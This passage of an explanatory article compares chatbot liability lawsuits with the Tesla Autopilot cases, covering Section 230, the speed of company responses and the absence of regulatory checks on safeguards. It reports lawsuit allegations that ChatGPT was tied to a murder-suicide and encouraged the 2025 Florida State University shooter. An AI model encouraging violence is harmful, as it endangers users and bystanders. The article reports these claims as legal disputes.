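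Chatbot makers can also argue that their product is speech, an argument Tesla could not make about a car's steering. Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, gives chatbot makers less protection. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that the law does not apply because OpenAI is itself the publisher of what ChatGPT writes.

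In some cases the victims were bystanders, as Elaine Herzberg was, and not the chatbot's users. A federal judge has let a lawsuit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide proceed alongside a similar case in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. In another lawsuit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

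The chatbot companies moved much faster than Tesla. OpenAI launched parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, while Tesla took years to recall Autopilot. Parental controls are easier to add than a redesign of how a car monitors its driver, but OpenAI also changed its model within months.

The value of a fast response is harder to judge when nobody checks whether the changes worked. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Autopilot recall had worked, but no American agency has done the same for a chatbot's safeguards. Lawsuits can bring out internal documents, but Garcia settled before a trial could make them public. As a result, other chatbot developers learned much less from her son's death than self-driving developers had learned from the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash.
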